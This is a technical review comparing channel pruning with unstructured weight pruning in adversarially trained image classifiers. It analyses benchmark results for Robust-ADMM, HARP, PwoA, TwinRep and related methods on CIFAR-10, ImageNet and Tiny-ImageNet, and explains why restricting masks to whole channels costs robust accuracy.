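For three of the four methods, channel pruning lowers robust accuracy by about 4 to 17 points compared with unstructured pruning. Clean accuracy is also lower. With Robust-ADMM on VGG16 it was 74.8% for unstructured pruning and 58.6% for channel pruning, and with HARP it was 80.7% and 66.5%. The drop in clean accuracy depends a good deal on the channel-pruning method, though. At 85% channel pruning, Vemparala and colleagues reported clean accuracy 6.21 points higher than Robust-ADMM's, with similar robustness.

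Channel pruning at the milder rates gave the following AutoAttack results. TwinRep prunes during training, so it has no unpruned network to start from.

| Method | ResNet18, unpruned | 50% | 75% | VGG16, unpruned | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-ADMM | 44.42 | 42.68 | 40.79 | 41.59 | 39.67 | 37.74 |
| HARP | 49.48 | 42.73 | 42.09 | 45.09 | 40.01 | 39.14 |
| PwoA | 49.48 | 44.79 | 37.85 | 45.09 | 30.15 | 24.91 |
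| TwinRep | – | 45.58 | 45.21 | – | 43.13 | 42.77 |

A network at a 50% channel-pruning rate keeps at least a quarter of its weights, whether the rate refers to filters or to weights, while an unstructured network at 90% keeps a tenth. HARP still had higher robust accuracy with the unstructured network, by 2.7 points on ResNet18 and 2.8 on VGG16. Robust-ADMM and PwoA did too, but their margins are a point or less and may be noise. TwinRep had higher robust accuracy with channel pruning.

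Most of HARP's loss in robust accuracy also comes in the first step. Halving the channels lowered ResNet18 from 49.5% to 42.7%, and the next two steps together lowered it by little more than another point. With Robust-ADMM, the losses start small and grow.

Piras and colleagues repeated their experiments on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. HARP's gap between unstructured and channel pruning nearly vanished on ResNet18 (45.39% and 45.25%) but was still almost five points on VGG16. PwoA's gap was 11 points on one network and 14 on the other. TwinRep's channel-pruned networks were slightly behind its unstructured ones, the opposite of CIFAR-10. These results are noisy. TwinRep on ResNet18 scored 37.3% with half the channels pruned and 45.3% with three quarters pruned, a difference that network size can't explain. Piras and colleagues had to extend several of the methods to SVHN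 themselves and couldn't get some models to train, so they drew their conclusions mainly from CIFAR-10.

### What "90%" counts in the benchmark

Piras and colleagues define sparsity as the fraction of "parameters" removed, where a parameter can be a single weight, filter, channel or kernel. A 90% rate in filter pruning therefore means removing 90% of the filters. Two of the four methods fit this definition. Robust-ADMM limits the number of filters that may remain in a layer, and TwinRep's published algorithm deletes a given percentage of the output channels. HARP's training loss, at least in its main form, instead compares the number of remaining weights with a target. PwoA's rate could refer to either filters or weights. So the same "90%" may leave about 1% of the weights in one row of the table and 10% in another.

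If the pruning rate is the share of weights removed, the first benchmark table is already a fair comparison. If it is the share of filters removed, a channel-pruned network at 90% should be compared with an unstructured one at 99%. The next table gives the AutoAttack accuracy of channel pruning at 90% minus that of unstructured pruning, in percentage points, under both interpretations. The matching is simple arithmetic on the published scores and doesn't come from Piras and colleagues.

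| Method | ResNet18, if 90% counts weights | ResNet18, if it counts filters | VGG16, if 90% counts weights | VGG16, if it counts filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-ADMM | −6.4 | +0.1 | −8.1 | +0.5 |
| HARP | −3.8 | −3.9 | −7.2 | −6.4 |
| PwoA | −16.8 | −0.4 | −12.1 | +3.0 |
| TwinRep | +1.4 | +8.2 | +0.3 | +3.7 |

For Robust-ADMM, the gap disappears if the channel-pruning rate counts filters. The unstructured networks at 99% reached robust accuracies of 37.21% on ResNet18 and 31.30% on VGG16, against 37.30% and 31.79% for channel pruning. The clean accuracies are also close (71.2% and 70.5% on ResNet18, 57.7% and 58.6% on VGG16). The unstructured figures do not look like a fluke, since Zhao and Wressnegger had earlier run Robust-ADMM at 99% and got 37.64% and 32.21% under AutoAttack, with a spread of 0.3 to 0.8 points between runs. PwoA's two ResNet18 networks also nearly match, with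 76.3% and 76.4% clean accuracy and 29.0% and 28.6% robust accuracy. Such agreement would be expected if the networks had the same number of weights and the pruning pattern made no difference, although it could be a coincidence.

Channel pruning and unstructured pruning are less evenly matched at lower compression. If 75% counts filters, it leaves 6.25% of the weights, slightly more than the 5% left by unstructured pruning at 95%. Even so, Robust-ADMM's channel-pruned networks trailed the unstructured ones by 1.8 points on ResNet18 and 0.7 on VGG16, and PwoA's trailed by 3.4 and 1.5. The tie at 1% of the weights may therefore be due more to unstructured pruning doing poorly than to channel pruning doing well. Robust-ADMM removes the same share of weights from every layer, and Zhao and Wressnegger found that varying the rate by layer raised its accuracy under PGD at 99% sparsity by 6 points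 on ResNet18 and 9 on VGG16.

This also explains why HARP is the only method whose result barely changes with the count. Its unstructured networks have almost the same robust accuracy at 90% and 99% sparsity (45.4% and 45.5% on ResNet18), so channel pruning trails by about 4 points on ResNet18 and 6 or 7 on VGG16 under either count. HARP is also the strongest of the four methods at unstructured pruning on both networks at every sparsity, except at 90% on ResNet18, where PwoA ties with it. It is therefore the best evidence in the benchmark that channel pruning does reduce robust accuracy relative to unstructured pruning.

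Shortcuts complicate the comparison further for ResNet18. If a mask zeroes 90% of the filters in each layer separately, the channels that reach the next block through the shortcut can all stay active. The first layer of each block then keeps 10% of its weights rather than 1%, and the whole network keeps about 5%. The matching unstructured network would be the one at 95% sparsity, where Robust-ADMM scored 42.6% and PwoA 41.3%, so gaps of 5 and 13 points would reappear. VGG16 has no shortcuts, so its results are a safer basis for comparison.

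### The TwinRep exception

TwinRep is the only method whose channel-pruned networks have higher robust accuracy than its unstructured ones at 90% compression on CIFAR-10. Unstructured pruning could have chosen the same masks, so the advantage must come from how TwinRep searches or trains, or from how the benchmark ran it.

The unstructured version of TwinRep probably trained badly at 99% sparsity in the benchmark, which would make its 8-point deficit in the table above mostly an artefact. Li and colleagues reported 76.2% clean accuracy for an unstructured ResNet18 at this sparsity, but Piras and colleagues got 65.0% with the same method. A stronger attack can't explain this 11-point difference, because clean accuracy is measured without an attack. Robust accuracy also fell by 11 points, from 47.1% under PGD to 36.1% under AutoAttack, which is about twice the drop that the change of attack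 usually causes.

The channel-pruned results, by contrast, are surprisingly high. The benchmark's ResNet18 had 78.4% clean accuracy with 90% of its channels removed, while Li and colleagues' best ResNet18 had 77.4% with only 70% removed. Perhaps the benchmark's training schedule suited channel pruning better, or perhaps its code removed less than the stated rate. It is hard to tell which without weight counts for these networks, so TwinRep's flat curve from 50% to 90% is weak evidence that channel pruning can cause almost no loss of accuracy.

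### A closer match, and CIFAR-100

Li and colleagues' own experiments are easier to compare at matched compression, because their algorithm specifies exactly what it deletes. They pruned either 50%, 60% or 70% of ResNet18's channels, or 70%, 90% or 99% of its individual weights. Removing 70% of the channels from every layer leaves about 9% of the weights, close to the 10% left by unstructured pruning at 90%.

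They tested ordinary magnitude pruning as a baseline, TwinRep, and a variant called Channel-Rep, which they designed for channel pruning. Besides CIFAR-10 they used CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs in a hundred classes. Robust accuracy under PGD was as follows:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 90% of weights | CIFAR-10, 70% of channels | CIFAR-100, 90% of weights | CIFAR-100, 70% of channels |
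|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude baseline | 48.2 | 37.1 | 25.6 | 18.5 |
| TwinRep | 49.3 | 45.9 | 26.7 | 20.6 |
| Channel-Rep | 48.2 | 47.7 | 25.7 | 23.5 |

Unstructured pruning has higher robust accuracy in every row. With plain magnitude pruning, the gap is 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100. With the best method for each pattern, it falls to 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 (49.3% against 47.7%) and 3.2 on CIFAR-100 (26.7% against 23.5%). The CIFAR-100 gap is also larger relative to robust accuracy, at about an eighth. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 also fell further, from 51.3% to 47.7%.

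Channel and unstructured pruning are closer in robust accuracy at the milder setting. Removing half the channels leaves about 25% of the weights, and the unstructured network closest in size keeps 30%. Channel-Rep reached 48.6% on CIFAR-10 and 25.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 49.6% and 26.9% for unstructured TwinRep. The unstructured network's extra weights may explain part of the difference.

The shortcut problem also applies here, but it only strengthens the result. If the shortcut channels stay active, a ResNet18 with 70% of its channels pruned keeps up to about 18% of its weights, nearly twice as many as its unstructured counterpart, and still does worse. But pruning channels more gradually could narrow the gap. Li and colleagues prune once, at epoch 30 of 100, and the magnitude baseline does especially badly when it loses most of its filters at once.

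### How much weaker attacks inflated the figures

Ye et al. and Li et al. measured these gaps with PGD, not AutoAttack. This affects the comparison if PGD overestimates robust accuracy by different amounts for the two patterns. When Piras et al. compared the originally published PGD accuracies with their own AutoAttack results, the difference varied by pattern.

For unstructured pruning, the original figures were 2.9 to 6.4 points higher, averaging about 4.6. This excludes one TwinRep figure that the benchmark lists at 95% sparsity but Li and colleagues report at 99%. For channel pruning, the original figures were 1.7 to 3.3 points higher, averaging 2.7, but there were only seven cases, six of them from Robust-ADMM. For Robust-ADMM alone, the overestimate was 3.3 points for unstructured ResNet18 and 5.1 for unstructured VGG16. It averaged 2.4 points for channel-pruned ResNet18 and 2.9 for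 channel-pruned VGG16.

Re-pruning accounts for part of each difference, and the Robust-ADMM case compares original unstructured networks at 93.75% sparsity with new ones at 90%. Zhao and Wressnegger measured the attack's effect more cleanly by running PGD and AutoAttack on the same networks. Accuracy was about 4.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, both for the unpruned ResNet18 (45.3% against 50.1%) and for HARP's unstructured network at 99% sparsity (45.6% against 50.4%). They give no such pair for channel pruning in the same comparison, so it is unclear whether channel-pruned networks lose less under AutoAttack or whether the seven cases are unrepresentative.

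If the two-point difference between the patterns is real, the PGD comparisons overstated the advantage of unstructured pruning by about two points. Ye and colleagues' matched gaps of 3 and 4 points would shrink to about 1 and 2. Li and colleagues' 1.6-point gap on CIFAR-10 would close, but part of their 3.2-point gap on CIFAR-100 would probably remain. HARP's gap in the benchmark wouldn't change, because Piras and colleagues measured both of its versions with AutoAttack.

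## Robust accuracy after pruning on ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, HARP could remove 99% of a network's weights with almost no loss of robust accuracy. At the same sparsity on ImageNet, the network loses about 60% of its robust accuracy. Zhao and Wressnegger measured this kind of loss for weight pruning on ImageNet, as did Piras and colleagues, but neither group pruned channels there. The ImageNet comparison therefore lacks channel-pruning results, and the nearest substitute is Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset.

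### Weight pruning on ResNet50

Zhao and Wressnegger used ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network with about 25.6 million weights, and a perturbation limit of 4/255. PGD training on ImageNet takes a great deal of computing, so they used free adversarial training, which takes less. It trains on each batch of images several times (four here) and uses each backward pass both to update the weights and to strengthen the perturbation for the next repeat. They then pruned the trained network with Robust-ADMM and HYDRA, which use the same pruning rate in every layer, and with HARP, which varies the rate by layer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

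| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 60.25 | 32.82 | 28.79 |
| HARP, 90% sparsity | 55.21 | 27.10 | 22.57 |
| HYDRA, 90% sparsity | 49.44 | 23.75 | 19.88 |
| Robust-ADMM, 90% sparsity | 35.26 | 14.35 | 11.01 |
| HARP, 99% sparsity | 34.62 | 14.67 | 11.24 |
| HYDRA, 99% sparsity | 27.00 | 12.23 | 10.09 |
| Robust-ADMM, 99% sparsity | 11.41 | 5.15 | 3.69 |

Accuracy depends heavily on the pruning method. HARP at 99% sparsity is about as accurate as Robust-ADMM at 90%, with a tenth of the weights. But at 99%, HARP leads HYDRA by only slightly more than one point under AutoAttack, compared with nearly five on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18.

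Robust accuracy falls faster than clean accuracy. Of the images that the unpruned ResNet50 classifies correctly, 48% stay correct under AutoAttack. For the network pruned with HARP, this share is 41% at 90% sparsity and 32% at 99%. On CIFAR-10, pruning ResNet18 to 99% sparsity with HARP barely changed the share (55% before, 57% after).

PGD accuracy also becomes a less reliable estimate of robustness as the network is pruned further. For the unpruned ResNet50, it is four points higher than AutoAttack accuracy, a difference equal to a seventh of the latter. For HARP at 99% sparsity, the difference is 3.4 points, but that is nearly a third of the AutoAttack accuracy.

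In the 2020 HYDRA paper, Sehwag and colleagues claimed the first robust compressed networks for ImageNet and a gain of up to 3.2 points over earlier methods at 99% sparsity. Zhao and Wressnegger found HYDRA 6.4 points ahead of Robust-ADMM under AutoAttack. The training and attacks differ, so the two leads need not match, but the difference suggests that the size of a method's advantage on ImageNet depends on who runs the baseline.

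Piras and colleagues added HARP and HYDRA on ResNet50 to their benchmark, with an intermediate sparsity of 95%. These are their AutoAttack accuracies:

| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 23.35 | 22.88 | 12.56 |
| HYDRA | 21.36 | 19.71 | 10.37 |

The stated limit for the benchmark as a whole is 8/255, but the ImageNet figures are all within 1.5 points of the 4/255 figures above, so the limit used here was almost certainly 4/255.

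Raising sparsity from 90% to 95% halves the number of remaining weights, but HARP loses only half a point of robust accuracy. It loses more than ten points when sparsity rises from 95% to 99%. Any spare capacity ResNet50 has on ImageNet seems to run out somewhere between 95% and 99% sparsity.

### What the harder task changes

At 99% sparsity, a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 keeps about 112,000 of its 11.2 million weights, and a ResNet50 for ImageNet keeps about 256,000. The ResNet50 has a little over twice as many weights left for a task with a hundred times as many classes and larger, more varied photographs. Robust training increases the need for parameters, because the network has to classify a whole neighbourhood of each image correctly. Piras and colleagues describe this as a need for a more complex decision boundary, which is harder to keep with fewer parameters.

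The last layer, which computes one score per class from the final channels, accounts for part of the difference. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 it has 512 × 10 = 5,120 weights, so keeping them all would use less than 5% of the weights allowed at 99% sparsity. In the ImageNet ResNet50 it has 2,048 × 1,000, or about 2.05 million, which is eight times the number allowed in the whole network at 99% sparsity. If every layer loses 99% of its weights, each class score depends on only about 20 of the 2,048 final channels.

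This may be why some rules for setting layer-wise rates that work on CIFAR-10 fail on ImageNet. Zhao and Wressnegger combined HYDRA with ERK and LAMP, two existing recipes for deciding how many weights each layer keeps. On CIFAR-10, LAMP raised HYDRA's accuracy under PGD at 99% sparsity by about four points on ResNet18 and six on VGG16. On ImageNet, both recipes made HYDRA worse:

| AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
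|---|---|---|
| HYDRA, same rate in every layer | 19.76 | 10.01 |
| HYDRA with ERK | 17.42 | 8.64 |
| HYDRA with LAMP | 16.95 | 7.78 |

Their plots of the surviving weights show that ERK and LAMP spread them fairly evenly over the network, while HARP kept more in the early layers and the last one. The researchers think this let HARP keep more information about the input and the output, but they didn't test this explanation separately, for instance by protecting only the last layer under LAMP.

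Besides being a harder task, the ImageNet experiments use a different network, a perturbation limit half as large, and a weaker training attack. Free adversarial training adds one step of 1/255 per repeat, while the CIFAR-10 networks trained against ten-step PGD. Training length probably doesn't explain the difference in results. ImageNet training repeats every batch four times, so its 5 pruning epochs and 25 fine-tuning epochs give the same number of weight updates per image as the 20 and 100 epochs on CIFAR-10.

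HARP loses about six points of robust accuracy when 90% of the weights are pruned, but almost nothing more when half of the remaining weights are pruned to reach 95% sparsity. A shortage of weights alone doesn't easily explain this. Some of the first loss may therefore come from the pruning and retraining procedure, and a better procedure might recover it.

### The missing half: channel pruning

Zhao and Wressnegger extend HARP to channel pruning only on CIFAR-10, where they compare networks with matched operation counts, reduced by up to a factor of twenty. Their ImageNet experiments prune only individual weights, as do those of Piras and colleagues.

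In *Robust filter pruning guided by deep frequency-features for edge intelligence*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2024) report that their channel-pruning method, FSRP, significantly improves robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. FSRP removes filters layer by layer according to the frequencies in their outputs. The abstract quantifies only one gain, a 14.1% improvement under AutoAttack for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 at a 90% pruning ratio. For ImageNet, it gives no network, pruning ratio or accuracy, and it doesn't specify whether the compared networks had equal numbers of parameters or operations. FSRP is also not among the four channel-pruning methods that Piras and colleagues reran. The claim is evidence of little more than that someone has tried channel pruning on robust ImageNet networks.

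The table below compares robust accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet50 on ImageNet at 4/255. A dash marks a value that neither Zhao and Wressnegger nor Piras and colleagues reported.

| Basis of comparison | Best weight-pruned network | Channel-pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of weights removed | 22.6–23.4 | – |
| 95% of weights removed | 22.9 | – |
| 99% of weights removed | 11.2–12.6 | – |
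| Equal operations | – | – |
| Equal running time | – | – |

It is possible to work out how narrow the missing networks would be. Suppose every layer, shortcuts included, keeps a fraction $c$ of its channels. The convolutions hold about 23.5 million weights and shrink with $c^2$. The last layer still needs a score for each of the 1,000 classes, so its 2.05 million weights shrink only with $c$. Matching a 99% sparse network then requires

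$$23.5\,c^2 + 2.05\,c = 0.256$$

in millions of weights, which gives $c \approx 0.07$. The first layer would go from 64 channels to four, the final 2,048 channels would become 142, and the last layer would hold more than half of all the weights. At 90% sparsity the answer is about 0.29, close to the 0.32 that the simple square-root rule gives.

Matching networks by operations instead of weights favors channel pruning. The last layer does almost none of ResNet50's multiplications, so removing 99% of the operations leaves about 10% of the channels, compared with 7% when matching by weights. HARP's sparse ResNet50 probably also keeps a larger share of the operations than of the weights, because HARP keeps proportionally more weights in the early layers, which work on large grids. The matching channel-pruned network could then be wider still.

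The gap between weight pruning and channel pruning, a few points on CIFAR-10, could well be larger on ImageNet. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the best weight-pruned and channel-pruned ResNet18 was twice as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, and a network with four channels in its first layer seems unlikely to match a sparse one that can keep weights anywhere. At 90% or 95% sparsity, where ResNet50 still has some spare capacity, it is less clear whether the gap would be larger.

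### Tiny-ImageNet as a substitute

In *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity*, Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) pruned channels from a ResNet50 on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. Their method, Module Robust Pruning and Fine-Tuning (MRPF), prunes each layer according to how sensitive the adversarial loss is to changes in that layer. They compared it with ordinary channel pruning followed by a simplified adversarial training, in which only a small share of the images (20%, for example) are adversarial. All the rows below rank channels with a Taylor criterion, which estimates how much the loss would change without each channel. The attacks use a perturbation limit of 8/255, twice the usual one for ImageNet.

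| ResNet50 on Tiny-ImageNet | Operations removed | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0% | 62.40 | 9.28 |
| Pruned, ordinary fine-tuning | 74.8% | 57.01 | 7.46 |
| Pruned, simplified adversarial training | 74.8% | 57.52 | 21.30 |
| MRPF | 72.6% | 59.63 | 25.26 |
| Pruned, simplified adversarial training | 84.0% | 55.55 | 19.32 |
| MRPF | 88.8% | 55.96 | 20.82 |

The pruned networks are far more robust than the unpruned one because the unpruned one had little or no adversarial training. The table has no adversarially trained network at full width, so it shows only how much robust accuracy falls with further pruning, not how much channel pruning lowers it in the first place. When MRPF goes from removing 73% of the operations to removing 89%, PGD accuracy falls by 4.4 points, or about a sixth. With channels ranked by magnitude, it falls by 3.5 points. Both losses are modest for a network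 left with 11% of its operations.

MRPF beats the simplified adversarial training by four points in the milder setting, although its network there is also slightly larger. Its 1.5-point advantage in the harsher setting is more convincing because its network uses fewer operations. Much of the robustness comes from the retraining. Bai and colleagues conclude that the criterion for ranking channels matters little compared with adversarial fine-tuning.

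These numbers may overstate robustness. A network without adversarial training usually scores close to zero under PGD at 8/255, so the unpruned ResNet50's 9.28% may be a sign of a weak attack. The same group's CIFAR-10 results are also surprisingly high. They report 55.4% under AutoAttack for a pruned VGG16, about ten points above the unpruned VGG16 that HARP starts from in the 2024 benchmark. The Tiny-ImageNet comparison uses PGD and FGSM but not AutoAttack.

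For weight pruning, the closest Tiny-ImageNet result comes from Zhao and Wressnegger, who compared HARP with DNR. Souvik Kundu and colleagues published DNR in 2021 as a method that prunes and regrows weights during a single adversarial training run. Both methods pruned a VGG16 to about 95% sparsity:

| VGG16 on Tiny-ImageNet, 95.2% sparsity | Clean | FGSM | Seven-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNR | 51.71 | 18.21 | 14.46 |
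| HARP | 50.35 | 19.06 | 15.84 |

HARP's accuracy is 1.4 points higher under PGD and 1.4 points lower on clean images, so the two methods are probably at different points on the usual trade-off between robust and clean accuracy.

MRPF's 25.3% robust accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet and HARP's 15.8% don't show that channel pruning outperforms weight sparsity, because the experiments aren't matched. MRPF prunes a ResNet50, which is deeper than HARP's VGG16, and the training recipes and PGD settings differ. MRPF's pruning rate also counts operations, while HARP's counts weights. If MRPF's 73% cut in operations came from narrowing every layer equally, it would leave roughly a quarter of the weights, about five times the share left in the sparse VGG16.

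### Vision transformers

All the ImageNet figures above are for one convolutional network. Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which use attention layers to relate patches of the image and have no convolutional channels in most of their layers. In these models, the closest equivalent of channel pruning is removing attention heads or narrowing the fully connected layers.

Piras and colleagues wrote in 2024 that combining pruning with adversarial robustness in vision transformers was an unexplored challenge. Bai and colleagues made a limited attempt with MobileViT-xs, a light network that mixes convolutions with attention. With 74% of its operations removed, it reached 43.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, against 52.0% for a ResNet pruned by a similar amount. The experiment didn't include a weight-pruned MobileViT, so it doesn't show which pruning pattern suits transformers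 better, on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNet.

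## Why removing whole channels leaves fewer good choices

On CIFAR-10, channel pruning usually ends a few points behind unstructured pruning even when both networks keep the same number of weights. Part of the reason is that channel pruning has far fewer possible masks, all of which are also available to unstructured pruning.

### Every channel mask is also an unstructured mask

Take a channel-pruned network with $k$ weights. Put the deleted filters back as zeros, together with the kernels in the next layer that read their outputs. The padded network has the original layer sizes and gives the same outputs as the small one. It is the original network under a mask with $k$ ones, which unstructured pruning allows. If $C_k$ is the set of channel masks with $k$ ones and $U_k$ is the set of all masks with $k$ ones, then $C_k$ lies inside $U_k$, and

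$$\min_{m \in U_k} \min_\theta R(\theta \odot m) \;\le\; \min_{m \in C_k} \min_\theta R(\theta \odot m),$$

where $R$ is the adversarial training loss. The search on the left covers every network on the right and many more, so its best result can't be worse.

The same inequality holds if column masks or 2:4 masks replace channel masks. It doesn't hold between channel pruning and 2:4 sparsity, because a filter that survives channel pruning can have four non-zero weights in a group of four, while a 2:4 mask allows only two. If half of a layer's filters held all of its large weights, channel pruning would beat 2:4 sparsity at the same weight count.

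The inequality concerns training loss and doesn't determine which network is more robust on test images. Adversarially trained networks overfit more than ordinary ones, so a network with a restricted mask could have higher training loss and still be more robust on test images.

The argument also compares the best mask of each kind, which real methods only approximate with heuristics, and the choice of heuristic can matter more than the pattern. In the HYDRA paper, Sehwag and colleagues removed half the filters of an adversarially trained VGG16 by magnitude, apparently in a single step. Robust accuracy under 50-step PGD fell from 51% to 34.7%, and clean accuracy after pruning was only 51.8%. Choosing filters by learned scores gave slightly better results, 38.0% robust and 52.9% clean. The VGG16 that Sehwag and colleagues pruned gradually in 2019 still had 45.3% robust accuracy under ten-step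 PGD and 80.5% clean accuracy at the same pruning rate. The attacks and training data differ, but the 2019 network was less robust before pruning, so a better starting point doesn't explain its lead.

The inequality also assumes equal weight counts, so it doesn't apply to networks matched on running time.

### Counting the masks

Suppose a layer is a 4-by-4 block of weights, with one row for each filter, and pruning must keep 8 of the 16. Unstructured pruning can keep any 8, which gives $\binom{16}{8} = 12{,}870$ masks. Under 2:4 sparsity, each row keeps 2 of its 4 weights in one of 6 ways, so the four rows allow $6^4 = 1{,}296$ masks. Removing two whole rows allows only $\binom{4}{2} = 6$ masks.

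The gap grows quickly with layer size. The last column below is for the layer introduced at the start, which has 128 filters, 64 input channels and 3-by-3 kernels.

| Pattern, keeping half the weights | 4 × 4 block | 8 × 8 block | 128-filter layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 12,870 | $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ | about $2^{73720}$ |
| 2:4 | 1,296 | $2.8 \times 10^{12}$ | about $2^{47646}$ |
| Whole filters | 6 | 70 | about $2^{124}$ |

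Hubara, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerated Sparse Neural Training*, call this number mask diversity and propose using it to rank sparsity patterns before training. They pruned a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 to 50% sparsity under several patterns, and clean accuracy rose with the number of available masks. They also took a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet with a 4:8 pattern and converted it to stricter patterns, adjusting the surviving weights on 1,000 images instead of retraining the network. Clean accuracy fell from 76.5% to 76.2% under 2:4 and 74.6% under 1:2, with sparsity still at 50%. They ran each experiment once, and they didn't attack any of the networks, so the link between mask diversity and robust accuracy is an extrapolation.

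A larger number of masks doesn't always help. Ye and colleagues pruned filters from adversarially trained ResNets of four different widths, always down to the same narrow network, which has four filters in its first layer. Starting from the narrowest of the four, the first layer had to keep 4 filters out of 8, which it can do in 70 ways. Starting from the widest, it had to keep 4 out of 64, which allows 635,376. Robust accuracy under PGD was almost identical from all four starting points:

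| Filters in the first layer before pruning | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 64.5 | 64.4 | 64.5 | 64.2 |
| Robust accuracy (PGD) | 37.9 | 37.8 | 38.0 | 38.0 |

Having few filters to choose from does not seem to have limited these networks' robustness. They all ended up with the same narrow layers, which may limit robustness whichever filters survive. The advantage of unstructured pruning over channel pruning is that it can produce networks with more channels and fewer weights in each.

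### What each pattern keeps in a small example

Give the 4-by-4 block some weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 & 0.5 & 0.8 \\ 0.1 & 0.7 & 0.1 & 0.2 \\ 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.5 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.3 & 0.1 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squares of all sixteen weights add up to 3.19. A simple way to compare masks is by the share of that sum that comes from the eight surviving weights.

| Pattern | Weights kept | Sum of squares | Share retained |
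|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 3.05 | 95.6% |
| 2:4 | the two largest in each row | 2.84 | 89.0% |
| Two whole rows | rows 1 and 3 | 2.34 | 73.4% |

The 2:4 mask differs from the unstructured one by only one weight. It can keep only two of the three large weights in row 1, so it drops a 0.5 and keeps a 0.2 in row 2 instead. Keeping whole rows does much more damage. It removes the 0.7 in row 2, the third-largest weight in the block, but keeps three weights of 0.1 because they are in rows 1 and 3. Five individually chosen weights would retain 79.9% of the sum, more than the eight weights in those rows. By this measure, the row-pruned block is about as good as an unstructured block with half as many weights.

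A weight's magnitude is only a proxy for its effect on the robust loss. A large weight may multiply an input that is nearly always close to zero, and a small one may feed a channel that later layers depend on. Sehwag and colleagues compared the weights kept by HYDRA and by magnitude pruning at 99% sparsity. Both methods discarded the very smallest weights, but HYDRA also discarded some large ones and kept smaller ones instead.

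Another of their experiments shows how much robustness a mask alone can add. They trained a VGG16 on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, which gave 95.0% clean accuracy and no robustness. They then searched for a mask that removed half the weights and minimised the adversarial loss, leaving the remaining weights at their original values. The masked network had 43.5% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 51.9% for their adversarially trained, unpruned network. The search could set about 15 million mask entries separately, whereas a channel mask for the same network has only about 4,000, one for each filter.

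### The same restriction inside a pruning algorithm

The algorithm of Ye and colleagues makes the restriction easy to see, because only one step changes from pattern to pattern. In that step it rebuilds its second copy, $z$, of each layer's weights $\theta$ as the closest table to $\theta + u$ that the pattern allows, where $u$ accumulates the differences between the weights and the copy so far. Each pattern has its own rule for finding it:

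- For filter pruning, add up the squares of $\theta + u$ over each filter, $\|(\theta+u)_{n,:,:,:}\|_F^2$. Keep the filters with the largest sums.
- For column pruning, add up the squares over each position, $\|(\theta+u)_{:,c,h,w}\|_F^2$, across all the filters. Keep the positions with the largest sums.
- For unstructured pruning, keep the single entries of $\theta + u$ with the largest absolute values.

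All entries outside the kept rows or columns become zero. In the 4-by-4 block with $u = 0$, the row sums are 1.71, 0.55, 0.63 and 0.30, so the filter rule keeps rows 1 and 3. The column sums are 1.22, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.85, so the column rule keeps columns 1 and 4, which retain 64.9% of the total. Column pruning does worse than filter pruning here only because of the numbers in this example, and it did better on CIFAR-10.

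Between rebuilds, the algorithm trains the weights adversarially with a penalty of $\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta - z + u\|^2$, where $\rho$ is a small constant. With $u = 0$, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squares of the weights set to zero in the copy $z$. In the example block, this sum is 0.14 under the single-weight rule and 0.85 under the filter rule, about six times as much. Filter pruning therefore pulls the weights much harder away from the values adversarial training would choose.

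The nesting argument applies exactly to each rebuild, since the closest unstructured copy is always at least as close as the closest filter-pruned one. It doesn't extend to the finished network, because the loss isn't convex and the algorithm reaches a local solution at best. A lucky run of filter pruning could therefore beat an unlucky run of unstructured pruning. Ye and colleagues did find the predicted order on CIFAR-10, and they attributed it to the coarser granularity of filter pruning.

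### Whether robust accuracy suffers more than clean accuracy

The inequality also holds when $R$ is the ordinary loss, and channel pruning does worse than weight pruning in ordinary networks too. *Bi-directional Masks for Efficient N:M Sparse Training* (2023) reports that removing whole filters or blocks severely reduces clean accuracy above 50% sparsity, whereas unstructured pruning can maintain the dense network's accuracy even at 90%. If restricting pruning to whole channels hurts robust accuracy more than clean accuracy, there must be some further reason.

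One possible reason is that adversarial training leaves fewer unneeded weights. Ye and colleagues found that adversarially trained VGG16 networks had fewer weights close to zero than naturally trained ones at full, half and quarter size, and concluded that robust networks are harder to prune. The comparison is a little uncertain because these networks use batch normalisation, which lets a filter's weights grow or shrink together without changing the output.

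Even if the finding is correct, it doesn't imply that channel pruning should be affected most. If all sixteen weights in the example block were equal, every mask that keeps eight would retain 50% of the sum of squares, whatever its pattern. Choosing weights individually helps most when a few large weights are scattered among many small ones. More even weights make every kind of pruning more damaging, but they also narrow the difference between the patterns.

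Sehwag and colleagues tested the need for weights more directly. They trained a small network, VGG4, from scratch at several sparsities, once on ordinary images and once adversarially. At 75% sparsity, the ordinary network reached 92% of the clean accuracy of a dense network trained the same way. The adversarially trained one reached only 74% of its dense counterpart's robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255, and 79% at 2/255. Larger networks such as VGG16 lost less accuracy, but their robust accuracy still fell faster than their clean accuracy.

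This experiment varied the number of weights, not their pattern, so it applies to channel pruning only if a channel-pruned network behaves like an unstructured network with fewer weights, as in the 4-by-4 example. If it does, the same effective loss of weights would harm an adversarially trained network more than an ordinary one.

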